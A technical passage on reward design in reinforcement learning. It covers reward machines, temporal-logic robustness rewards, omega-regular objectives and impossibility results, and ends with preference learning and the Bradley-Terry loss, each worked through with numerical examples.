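One test of CRM used an office grid where an agent had to learn four tasks, such as fetching coffee and taking it to an office without stepping on decorations. Over 60 runs, agents with CRM learned to do all four tasks optimally, and far sooner than agents that used plain Q-learning on the product process. The gap was wider in a larger world where the agent had to gather materials and build objects. In another test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It averaged 9 laps by the end of training with CRM, while the same algorithm without CRM did no better than a random policy even after 30 million training steps.

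CRM helps when the agent can make progress on one stage of the task while attempting another. It worked unreliably when the robot had to run to a distant point and got its reward only there, because steps short of that point earn no reward in any automaton state. A hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the automaton, did best on this task. But it can settle on a suboptimal policy overall, because each policy finishes its own stage as fast as possible. In the office, for example, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. Both methods also need more computation per step than plain Q-learning, because they make several updates instead of one.

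### Potentials over automaton states

The reward of 1 for finishing is sparse, so Camacho and colleagues use the automaton to compute a potential that also gives the agent rewards along the way. They treat the automaton as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen at will, so the computation requires no knowledge of the map. From q₁ the agent can finish in one step, so the value v(q₁) is 1. From q₀ it needs two steps, so v(q₀) is 0.9. The values of q₂ and q₃ are 0.

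They then set the potential of each pair to minus this value, Φ = −v, whatever the cell. The minus sign is surprising, because the ideal potential described earlier was the optimal value itself, with a plus sign. Either sign preserves the optimal policies. The resulting rewards look very different, however:

| Transition | Task reward | Shaping with Φ = −v | Shaping with Φ = +v |
|---|---|---|---|
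| stay in q₀ | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| q₀ to q₁ (wood) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay in q₁ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| q₁ to q₂ (factory) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| q₀ to q₃ (lava) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| q₁ to q₃ (lava) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The column for Φ = −v matches the numbers that Camacho and colleagues give for the coffee task, whose automaton has the same shape.

Take the best walk: middle, wood, middle, factory. The automaton goes from q₀ to q₁, stays there for one step, and then moves to q₂. With Φ = −v, the discounted shaping is

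0 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.9

which equals −Φ(q₀), as the telescoping sum requires. Adding the task reward of 0.81 gives 1.71. An agent that steps straight into lava collects 0.9 in shaping and nothing else. The best walk is therefore ahead by 0.81, exactly as it was without shaping. With Φ = +v, the totals are −0.09 and −0.9, and the difference is again 0.81.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use the same potential and say that the minus sign encourages the agent to move towards completion. The rewards give little support for this, since the agent earns 0 for picking up the wood but 0.09 for an idle step before it. It also earns 0.9 at once for entering the lava, which they acknowledge. They note that the theorem does not allow different potentials for good and bad endings.

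Whether the reward for lava does any harm depends on the agent's starting estimates, which set the targets of Q-learning's first updates, as in Müller and Kudenko's analysis. A step into lava ends the episode, so its target is the reward alone. For an agent in the middle cell without wood, the targets are:

| Step from the middle | Φ = −v, estimates start at 0 | Φ = −v, estimates start at 2 | Φ = +v, estimates start at 0 |
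|---|---|---|---|
| to the wood | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| to the factory | 0.09 | 1.89 | −0.09 |
| into lava | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

An agent whose estimates start at 0 initially rates lava highest, much as the agents on the lava grid did, while one whose estimates start at 2 rates it lowest. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all estimates at 2 in their grid experiments, which may be why the minus sign caused no visible trouble. With a plus sign, the targets are in the right order even when the estimates start at 0.

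In the experiments, this shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in both grid worlds. Camacho and colleagues found no benefit in 30 runs in a world of moving coloured balls, where the agent used a neural network, and in the later study shaping made every method worse when the agent had to learn ten tasks at once. Neither study established the cause. One limitation is that the potential changes only when the automaton changes state, so the agent gets no guidance about which direction the wood is in. A designer who knows the map can add an estimate of distance.

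Some researchers reward progress through the automaton directly instead. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) shows how this can change the optimal policy. In its example, an agent must collect an orange and a blue flag in either order within 25 steps while avoiding a yellow one, and it earns 1 for each flag. One policy takes the blue flag on step 10 and then runs out of time, for a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. Another completes the task by taking the orange flag on step 16 and the blue one on step 20, but its return is lower, at 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34.

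They fix this by increasing the reward for stages the agent has not yet reached. After one update, the second flag is worth 101, and the policy that completes the task earns about 13.85. They proved that after enough updates, at least one optimal policy gets as far through the task as any policy can. In 10 runs per method, this approach generally beat reward machines with potential-based shaping.

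The advantage was greatest in tasks that the agent could not complete, for instance because the office was blocked. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to potentials being unable to separate good endings from bad ones. Policy invariance is a simpler explanation. If the agent is rewarded only for completing the task and cannot complete it, every policy has a return of 0, and potential-based shaping keeps them all tied. A designer who wants partial progress to count has to include it in the task reward.

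### Robustness as a reward

An automaton tracks only whether a proposition is true, so it treats a robot that misses its target by a centimetre the same as one that misses by a metre. The robustness degree is a real number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) uses this number directly as the reward, without an automaton.

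Their propositions are inequalities of the form f(s) < c, where f is a measurement such as a distance. The robustness of the inequality is the margin c − f(s), which is positive if it holds and negative if it does not. The following rules combine the margins:

- "not φ" has minus the robustness of φ.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" has the smallest robustness of φ over the remaining steps, and "eventually φ" the largest.

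A positive result means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it violates it.

As an example, put the earlier task on a line. The wood is at 0 metres, the factory is at 3 metres, and lava begins at 4 metres. The agent must come within 0.5 metres of the wood and then of the factory. One trajectory visits four positions:

| Step | Position | Wood: 0.5 − distance | Factory: 0.5 − distance | No lava: 4 − position |
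|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −2.3 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.9 | −2.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

From each step onward, the largest factory margin is 0.4, so "eventually factory" has robustness 0.4 throughout. The robustness of "wood and eventually factory" is the smaller of the wood margin and 0.4 at each step, which gives −0.5, 0.3, −1.0 and −2.4. The "eventually" in front takes the largest of these, 0.3. "Always not lava" takes the smallest lava margin, 1.1. The whole formula therefore has robustness 0.3, the smaller of 0.3 and 1.1, and the trajectory satisfies it.

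Failed attempts also receive graded scores. The robustness would have been −1.0 if the agent had stopped after step 2, at 1.5 metres, and −0.5 if it had reached 2 metres before stopping. A reward given only for completion would be 0 in both cases.

Li and colleagues compared this reward with two hand-written ones on a simulated three-joint arm. The first task was to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles, and the second was to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. One hand-written reward assigned fixed values to goals and obstacles. The other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a search. They ran each condition four times.

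On the first task, the tuned sum of distances did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed rewards. The comparisons somewhat favour robustness, because Li and colleagues scored all the agents by it, and only one group had trained on it.

This objection does not apply to a test on a real robot, in which a two-armed Baxter had to put a piece of bread into a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, and open its gripper only at the slot. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-tuned reward never learned when to open the gripper. Ten trials of one policy are not many, but the difference is as large as it could be. These results showed early on that a reward generated from a formula could train a robot on a task with several stages.

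### What goes wrong with robustness

Because the rules take minimums and maximums, a single moment usually determines the whole score. In the example, that moment is the visit to the wood, with its margin of 0.3. If the agent finished at exactly 3.0 metres instead of 2.9, the factory margin would rise to 0.5, but the robustness would still be 0.3. Coming close to lava once gives the same score as staying equally close for fifty steps. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs learning to whichever part of the task is currently worst, but it also means that improvements elsewhere earn no reward. The agent also receives the score only at the end of the trajectory, so it gets no indication of which of its actions mattered.

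Taking the smallest of several margins also assumes that they are on similar scales. Baxter's gripper position runs from 0 to 100, while its distance from the slot is a fraction of a metre. If the gripper is 20 units too far open and the hand is 0.3 metres from the slot, the robustness is −20, and moving the hand closer does not change it. The agent may then adjust only the gripper. Li and colleagues manually rescaled the gripper's margins to prevent this, which brings back some of the tuning the formula was meant to avoid.

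A more basic problem is that the agent maximises expected robustness rather than the probability of success. Suppose a cautious policy satisfies the formula in nine runs out of ten with a robustness of 0.1, and fails in the tenth with a robustness of −2. Its average is −0.11. A bold policy scores 1 in half of its runs and −0.1 in the other half, for an average of 0.45. The agent will prefer the bold policy, although it succeeds less often. In the product process, a reward of 1 for completion ranks the two policies correctly if there is no discounting.

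### Scoring the formula at every step

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses two of these problems. It gives every proposition a value between 0 and 1, which makes the units comparable, although the designer still has to choose the scales. A quantitative monitor, which is a finite-state machine with numerical registers, computes the formula's value at every step and gives the agent that value as a reward. The registers hold running minimums and maximums. For "eventually factory", one register holds the agent's maximum closeness to the factory so far. If the closeness is 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.4, the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The size of the monitor grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

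Adalat and Belardinelli compared quantitative monitors with Boolean ones, which give a reward only when the formula is true, and with the hand-written rewards supplied with 12 standard environments. They used a separate score for task completion, averaged over training. Quantitative monitors scored higher than Boolean ones in 11 environments. The biggest gain was in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link arm. Quantitative monitors scored 95 per cent there, and Boolean ones scored 5 per cent. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world, where quantitative monitors scored 59 per cent and Boolean ones 62 per cent. The researchers explain that distances can mislead an agent in grids because they ignore obstacles.

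The hand-written rewards still scored highest in 9 of the 12 environments. In Cartpole, for example, the hand-written reward scored 45 per cent and the monitor 33, even though the completion score was an average of the same two quantities that the monitor rewarded. Some of the hand-written rewards used information that the monitors did not have. The evidence therefore supports graded formulas over true-or-false ones, but does not show that they can replace a carefully written reward.

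If the agent receives the formula's value as a reward at every step, it can also collect more reward by never finishing the task, as in the bicycle example. Suppose completing the task gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while waiting just outside the factory gives 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 8. It would be safer to use the monitor's value as a potential, so that the agent receives only the discounted change in it.

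For that to work, the agent's state would have to include the registers. The monitor's own reward can depend on them too. In the example above, the third reward was 0.5 only because of an earlier step, which is not recorded in the agent's position or the monitor's state. Adalat and Belardinelli define a product process that includes the monitor's state but not its registers, so its rewards can still depend on the past.

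### Where the propositions come from

To use either the automaton or the robustness degree, someone must define how to evaluate each proposition from the state of the world. In a grid, this takes one line of code per cell. A warehouse robot may need a proposition such as "within reach of the shelf, holding item H123, with a load under 10 kilograms", which combines positions, an inventory code and a weight. Designers usually write separate code for each proposition, and a new task needs new code.

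*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer write such conditions inside the formula, as first-order logic statements about numbers, codes and other data. The program replaces each condition with a plain proposition and builds the usual automaton. At every step, a general-purpose solver checks which conditions hold, and so acts as the labelling function. To keep this tractable, the method excludes conditions that compare a variable's current value with its next one, while the temporal operators still express ordering over time.

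The completion reward is still sparse, so they combined CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. They compared the combination with using either method alone or neither, in 20 runs per method on four driving tasks in a car park. The combination performed best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method to learn a successful policy on one of the hardest.

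A solver can evaluate a condition exactly, but only if the data are right. Real sensors make mistakes, and these matter more than their error rates suggest. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it fires, the probability that the agent has really found coffee is

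(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Cells without coffee are so much more common that about a third of its signals are false. One false signal moves the automaton to the next state, and nothing moves it back. If errors are independent from step to step, an agent that walks for 50 steps without finding coffee has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one false signal, after which it would head for the office without coffee.

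Parac and colleagues replace the single automaton state with a belief, a probability for each state the machine might be in, and compute the shaping reward from that belief. Their method also learns the reward machine from noisy traces. It searches for a simple machine that explains most of the traces, giving less weight to the less certain ones. In grid and continuous environments, it performed about as well as agents given a hand-built machine, and better than an agent that used a recurrent neural network for memory. However, the method assumes that the agent learns with certainty when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. A person watching the robot could supply that information during training.

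## Tasks that never end and the limits of translation

A robot that must keep returning to its charger never completes its task, so there is no last step at which a program could reward it for finishing. A program can still build an automaton for such a task and form the product process, but turning that automaton into a reward is harder, and for some kinds of reward it is impossible.

### Infinite traces and Büchi acceptance

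Suppose the robot must also stay out of the kitchen. In linear temporal logic, now over infinite traces, the task is

always (eventually charger), and always (not kitchen)

"Always eventually" means that at every step the robot will visit the charger again at some later step, so it visits infinitely often. No finite part of a trace can show whether it will, because the robot may stop visiting after a thousand visits or return after a thousand steps away.

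A Büchi automaton handles this by marking some states as accepting and accepting any trace that visits at least one of them infinitely often. The robot's automaton needs three states: one for ordinary steps, an accepting one for steps at the charger, and a trap for the kitchen. The frequency of the visits doesn't matter, so charging on every 20th step is as good as charging on every second one.

Tasks that Büchi automata can express are called omega-regular. They include everything LTL can express and some things it cannot, such as "the light is on at every even-numbered step".

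Some of these tasks require a guess. For example, "eventually always charger" means that the robot must at some point reach the charger and never leave again, but its past movements don't show whether the latest arrival is the final one. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton handles this with a single guess, after which its transitions are deterministic. In the product process, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent, and an agent that guesses too early cannot satisfy the automaton in that episode.

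### Why a reward for each visit fails

The obvious translation gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton enters an accepting state. Suppose the robot has two routes. On the patrol, it reaches a charger on every 20th step for ever. On the other route, it charges on each of the first 10 steps and then falls into a trap with no charger. With γ = 0.9, the returns are

patrol: 0.9¹⁹ + 0.9³⁹ + 0.9⁵⁹ + … ≈ 0.15

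trap: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.51

The agent learns to take the route into the trap, which satisfies the specification with probability zero.

A discount factor above about 0.995 would give the patrol the higher return here, but in other tasks no discount factor helps. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to reach an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 50 per cent chance of reaching one on every step and a 50 per cent chance of never reaching any. The risky policy earns at least five times as much at any discount factor, because it collects ten times as many rewards half the time. It is still the worse policy, since it satisfies the specification only half the time.

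Hahn and colleagues also found an error in a 2014 method that took its rewards from a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton can have several alternative acceptance conditions, and the method rewards only one of them, chosen in advance. In their example, an agent starts in one corner of a 2 × 2 grid and can rest or move to a random neighbouring cell. It must eventually stay for ever in one of the two cells next to the start, and it must never enter the opposite corner. The best policy is to move once and then rest, which always succeeds. If only one of the two cells brings a reward, an agent that lands in the other moves on and risks entering the forbidden corner. When all moves are equally likely, it succeeds only two times in three. Büchi automata have a single acceptance condition, so this problem does not arise.

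### A random jump to a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues proposed a repair that makes repeated visits count without letting the agent accumulate rewards for them. They add a sink, a state that the agent never leaves, to the product process. On each accepting transition, the agent jumps to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is slightly below 1. Only the sink gives a reward, so the agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching it.

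An agent that keeps making accepting transitions forever reaches the sink with probability 1, while an agent that makes only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. With ζ = 0.99, the patrol therefore scores 1 and the route into the trap scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, so the patrol correctly ranks higher.

If some policy satisfies the specification with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 gives a correct optimum. Otherwise ζ has to be large enough. Suppose the patrol succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, because a door on the way may jam permanently. With ζ = 0.9 the patrol scores 0.6 and the trap route scores 0.65, so the agent again chooses the trap. The patrol scores higher only if ζ is above about 0.912.

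Hahn and colleagues proved that a sufficient threshold always exists. Let δ be the gap in success probability between the best policy and the best of the policies that fall short of it. Let f be the largest number of accepting transitions that any policy can expect to make before it settles into its long-run behaviour. Since those early transitions raise a policy's score by at most (1 − ζ)f, it is enough that

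(1 − ζ)f < δ

In the example, f is 10 and δ is 0.6, so any ζ above 0.94 is safe. But both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Computing δ also requires knowing how well the best policies do.

An extremely large ζ makes the reward sparse. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it first reaches the sink. On the patrol, this takes 200,000 steps.

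Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models and checked the learned success probabilities with a program that had access to the true ones. In one model, the agent chooses between two chains: one is full of accepting transitions but ends badly, and the other has none but ends well. The theorem allows any ζ here, because the second chain always succeeds. With small values of ζ, however, Q-learning gave both chains nearly the same score after 20,000 episodes, so the resulting policy chose between them at random. It succeeded half of the time unless ζ was close to 1.

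### Two discount factors

The sink scheme has no discounting, and this can mislead Q-learning. If every estimate starts at 1 and a step gives no reward, the target for the update is also 1, so the estimate never falls. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a scheme that uses two discount factors:

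| State | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

An agent that is always in an accepting state earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. After k accepting states followed by a trap, the return is at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ, the same expression as for the sink. The second discount factor applies while the agent travels between accepting states, and it has to be much closer to 1 than γ_B, or the journeys use up most of the return:

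| γ_B | γ | Patrol | Trap route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy's return approaches its probability of satisfying the specification as the discount factors γ and γ_B approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, any policy that is optimal for a γ above some threshold also maximizes that probability. The threshold depends on the smallest difference in success probability between any two policies, which again depends on the unknown environment. A designer who adds a potential to this scheme has to use each state's own discount factor in the shaping reward, or the potentials no longer cancel.

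The experiments used 0.99 and 0.99999. In one task, a robot in a nursery had to repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and fetch an adult only if the baby woke. The automaton had 47 states and the product process had 940. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned to do all of this.

### Rewards that grow with the number of visits

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, extended the scheme by counting visits to accepting states. The reward for a visit grows with the count, up to a limit U, and the discount factor after a reward r is 1 − r. Accepting states that are easy to find but can be visited only a few times then yield little reward. Suppose the first visit earns 0.01, the second 0.02, and so on up to 0.1. The trap route, with its ten accepting visits,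 is then worth 0.43, compared with 0.65 if every visit earned 0.1.

They also offer formulas for the two parameters. If C is the expected number of accepting visits before a policy ends in failure, they set U = 1/C. The formula for γ uses the number of steps between accepting visits and the number of other steps before the agent settles into success. These formulas are a rough guide and do not guarantee a correct result. For the patrol and the trap, they give U = 0.1 and γ ≈ 0.995. With every reward at the limit, which the scheme allows, the trap route is still worth 0.65 and the patrol only about 0.5. With U = 0.01 and γ = 0.9999, the patrol is worth 0.84 and the trap route 0.10.

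For an environment that is not fully known, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest using the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability as an upper limit for C. This limit can be far too low. Suppose an agent must succeed at ten steps in a row, each with probability 0.5, and every failure sends it back to the start. It visits the start about 1,000 times on average, while the suggested limit is 22.

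In experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska combined the counter with updates for every automaton state at once, as in CRM, and ran each method 100 times. On a slippery 8 × 8 grid, the combination found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, while three earlier methods, including the sink and the two discount factors, had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. On another task, learning failed when they raised U from 0.1 to 0.5 or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.9, but lowering U or raising γ did no harm.

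*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the sink and two-discount schemes as "LTL-in-the-limit". At any fixed setting, the agent maximises a substitute for the specification. Policies that are optimal for the substitute are also optimal for the specification in some environments but not in others, and the agent cannot tell which kind of environment it is in.

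### No faithful translation to a discounted reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) makes precise the question of whether a better scheme could do without the threshold. A faithful translation produces a reward from the states, actions, labels and specification, without using the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward must also maximise the probability of satisfying the specification. Like policy invariance, this has to hold in every environment.

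No faithful translation to a discounted reward exists, even for a task as simple as "eventually reach the goal". The proof compares two versions of a small world in which the agent can step directly towards the goal or enter a waiting room.

In the first version, the direct step always reaches the goal and the waiting room has no exit, so a faithful reward must give the direct step a higher return by some margin ε.

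In the second version, the direct step fails permanently with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and the waiting room has an exit to the goal that opens with a tiny probability at each step. An agent that keeps waiting will eventually get out with probability 1, so waiting satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the direct step with only 0.99. But the agent will probably wait a very long time, receiving exactly the same rewards as in the first version. If the exit opens rarely enough, discounting will have reduced all later rewards to less than ε by the time the agent leaves. The direct step still has the higher return, so maximising the reward gives the wrong policy.

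For example, suppose the reward is 1 for entering the goal, γ = 0.9, and the exit opens with probability 0.001 per step. The direct step is worth 0.99 and the waiting room about 0.009. A discount factor above roughly 0.99999 would make the waiting room worth more, but it would not be high enough if the exit opened once in a billion steps. The designer has to fix γ first, and for any choice, some environment is slow enough to make it fail. The proof allows the reward to depend on the entire history, so more memory does not help.

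The sink scheme falls outside this result because it changes the environment as well as the reward. Alur and colleagues also proved a limit for translations that make such changes, provided a program can simulate the new environment without knowing the probabilities. In the task "never fall", an agent might stand on a ledge that breaks with probability q at each step. Staying there is safe if q is zero, but if q is even one in a million, an agent that stays is certain to fall eventually. An arbitrarily small change in the environment can therefore turn the best policy into the worst. Discounted returns change only slightly when the probabilities do, so no translation of this kind can ensure that policies close to optimal for a discounted reward are close to optimal for the specification. Alur and colleagues left open whether such a translation could preserve the exact optimum.

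### No guarantee after finitely many steps

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) showed that learning directly from the specification, instead of from rewards, does not remove the difficulty. The paper uses a standard criterion called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A learner meets it if, for any tolerance and any permitted chance of failure, we can state in advance a number of steps after which its policy will be within that tolerance of optimal, with at most that chance of failure. The number may depend on the size of the environment but not on its transition probabilities. Some algorithms meet this criterion for discounted rewards.

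Yang and colleagues proved that a learner can meet it for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a trace satisfies the formula. "The light is on for the first two steps" qualifies, while "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall" do not.

The proof again uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, each of which usually leaves it there. With a small probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. Until the agent has seen one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. The probability of seeing one in N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 0.001 when N is a million and p is one in a billion. For any N chosen in advance, p can be so small that the agent will probably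 still be guessing after N steps.

The rare transition hardly affects a discounted return, because it will probably come too late to add much, but it determines whether the agent eventually reaches the goal. Discounting makes a task learnable by ignoring the distant future, which is also why it cannot faithfully express "eventually reach the goal". The delivery tasks that end have the same difficulty if they have no deadline.

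The theorem rules out a guarantee for all environments, but an algorithm may still learn quickly in most of them. Yang and colleagues list the ways around the theorem. A designer can set a deadline, accept an estimate that may be uninformative, change the objective, as the limit schemes do, or assume something about the environment. For instance, if every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the agent can calculate how long it needs to explore.

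### A faithful translation to average reward

Without discounting, the designer can use the long-run average reward per step. For the task "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues give a reward of 0 on each step before the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step after. The time taken to reach the goal doesn't affect the long-run average, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal.

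"Again and again" is harder to translate, and Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels can translate it faithfully to average reward. Such a machine must give a higher average to an agent that is always at the charger than to one that never is. But an agent that charges once in a million steps satisfies the specification and has almost the same average as one that never charges. Maximising average reward therefore favours a policy with a 99 per cent chance of always being at the charger over this agent, which is certain to succeed.

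In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) found a faithful translation by having the machine also take the environment's states and the agent's actions as input. As in the wood and factory task, a reward that depends only on the current step is not enough. For example, if a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a single visit does not affect its long-run average reward unless the machine records the visit.

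A second difficulty is that an agent can stay where success is possible and never succeed. In a world of two neighbouring cells, one with the charger, the agent can always choose to charge, so a reward for merely being in these cells would also go to an agent that never charged. The machine therefore selects one loop that passes through the charger, gives a reward of 1 on every step while the agent follows that loop, and stops the rewards if the agent leaves it.

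Selecting the loop requires knowing which transitions are possible. Le and colleagues first assume this knowledge, then remove the assumption by having the machine record every transition the agent has made so far. The machine looks for loops in this partial map, adds each new transition the agent discovers, and can then start giving rewards again. A loop in the partial map may be false, because one of its actions might occasionally lead out of it. But an agent that follows the loop forever will see every such exit with probability 1, so a false loop cannot yield rewards indefinitely.

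The proof uses two facts. No policy has an average reward higher than its probability of satisfying the specification, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's probability of success. The best average reward therefore equals the best success probability. A policy whose average reward is within 0.05 of the best also has a success probability within 0.05 of the best, a guarantee that a discounted reward cannot give.

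The machine can be enormous because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen. With only 100 possible transitions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine doesn't have to be larger than the task automaton.

Average reward is also harder to learn than discounted reward. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems with ever smaller errors. The k-th problem has a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and a probability of failure of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the algorithm fails only finitely often, and from some point on every policy it returns is optimal. This was the first proof that an agent can learn any omega-regular task in the limit. Consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, the agent cannot detect when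 it has reached that point. The proof also assumes finitely many, fully observable states.

### Value functions without a sum of rewards

In 2026 several researchers instead defined values directly on the formula. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026), for example, defines the value of a state as the highest robustness degree that any continuation can achieve. This value is a maximum over whole trajectories, so it involves no sum of rewards and no discounting.

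This creates a new problem, which they show with a two-state example. The task is to reach state 1 eventually, and the agent can move there from state 0 at any time. Because state 1 remains available after another step in state 0, staying and moving both always have the highest possible value. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may therefore stay in state 0 forever. With an ordinary discounted reward, each delay would reduce the agent's return.

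Their solution is to choose a continuation that reaches the best score in the fewest steps, which requires the policy to remember part of its history. For tasks such as "visit both rooms again and again", the policy uses this rule to reach the first room, then the second, and then starts over. The method covers many combinations of "until", "next" and "always", but not every formula with operators nested inside "always". It also assumes that the agent's actions have predictable results, so it does not handle the rare transitions that the impossibility results rely on.

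The values can also be used to filter another policy's actions, overriding an action only if it would make the specification impossible to satisfy. In a demonstration by So and colleagues, a small drone's own policy only steered it toward a worksite. The drone completed its task with a filter for the whole specification, but crashed or got stuck with no filter or with one that only prevented collisions. A filtered policy is guaranteed to satisfy the specification if every "until" has a deadline, but the drone's task did not meet this condition.

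Discounting helps learning algorithms by giving the Bellman equation a single solution, and it can do this without changing the sign of this kind of value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives each moment a score that is negative inside the target and positive outside, discounts it by the time elapsed, and takes the lowest result along the trajectory. Discounting may shrink a score of −0.5 inside the target to −0.18, but the score stays negative, so the sign still shows whether the agent can reach the target. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) computes values for formulas with time limits by breaking the formulas into simpler problems of this type.

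## Fitting a reward to comparisons of trajectories

When a reward is hard to write down, as it is for folding a shirt, preference learning uses people's judgements of which attempt is better. It fits a reward function, called the reward model, so that the attempts people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. An agent then trains on the model's scores.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Their method runs three processes side by side:

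1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves its policy, using the reward model's scores as rewards.
2. The program selects pairs of segments, which are short stretches of the agent's trajectories, and shows them to a person as video clips one or two seconds long. The person picks one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the judgements so far.

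The person only has to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate or score it. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. A program can also compare the segments, for example a task automaton that checks which one got further.

Some later versions, including the one in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), run the steps in turn rather than at the same time. Either way, people have to keep judging clips during training, because an improving agent reaches situations that the early clips never showed, where it can exploit mistakes in the reward model. But each refit changes the reward the agent is training on, as *B-Pref* (2021) warns. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, because these had coped well with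 changing rewards.

### From judgements to a reward

To fit the reward model, the program needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the reward model's scores over the two segments. The predicted probability that the judge prefers segment 1 is

P = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)]

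The modeled probability that one trajectory is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their summed rewards. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 2 over the first segment and 1 over the second. Then the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's answer. If the judge calls the segments equal, the loss is the average of the losses for preferring the first and preferring the second.

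| Judge's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| segment 1 is better | −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 |
| segment 2 is better | −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 |
| equally good | 0.81 |

The program then adjusts the reward model to lower the total loss over all judgements. Unexpected judgements have more influence. If the judge agrees with the prediction, a small increase in the difference between the sums lowers the loss by 0.27 times that increase, whereas if the judge disagrees, an equally small decrease lowers the loss by 0.73 times that decrease.

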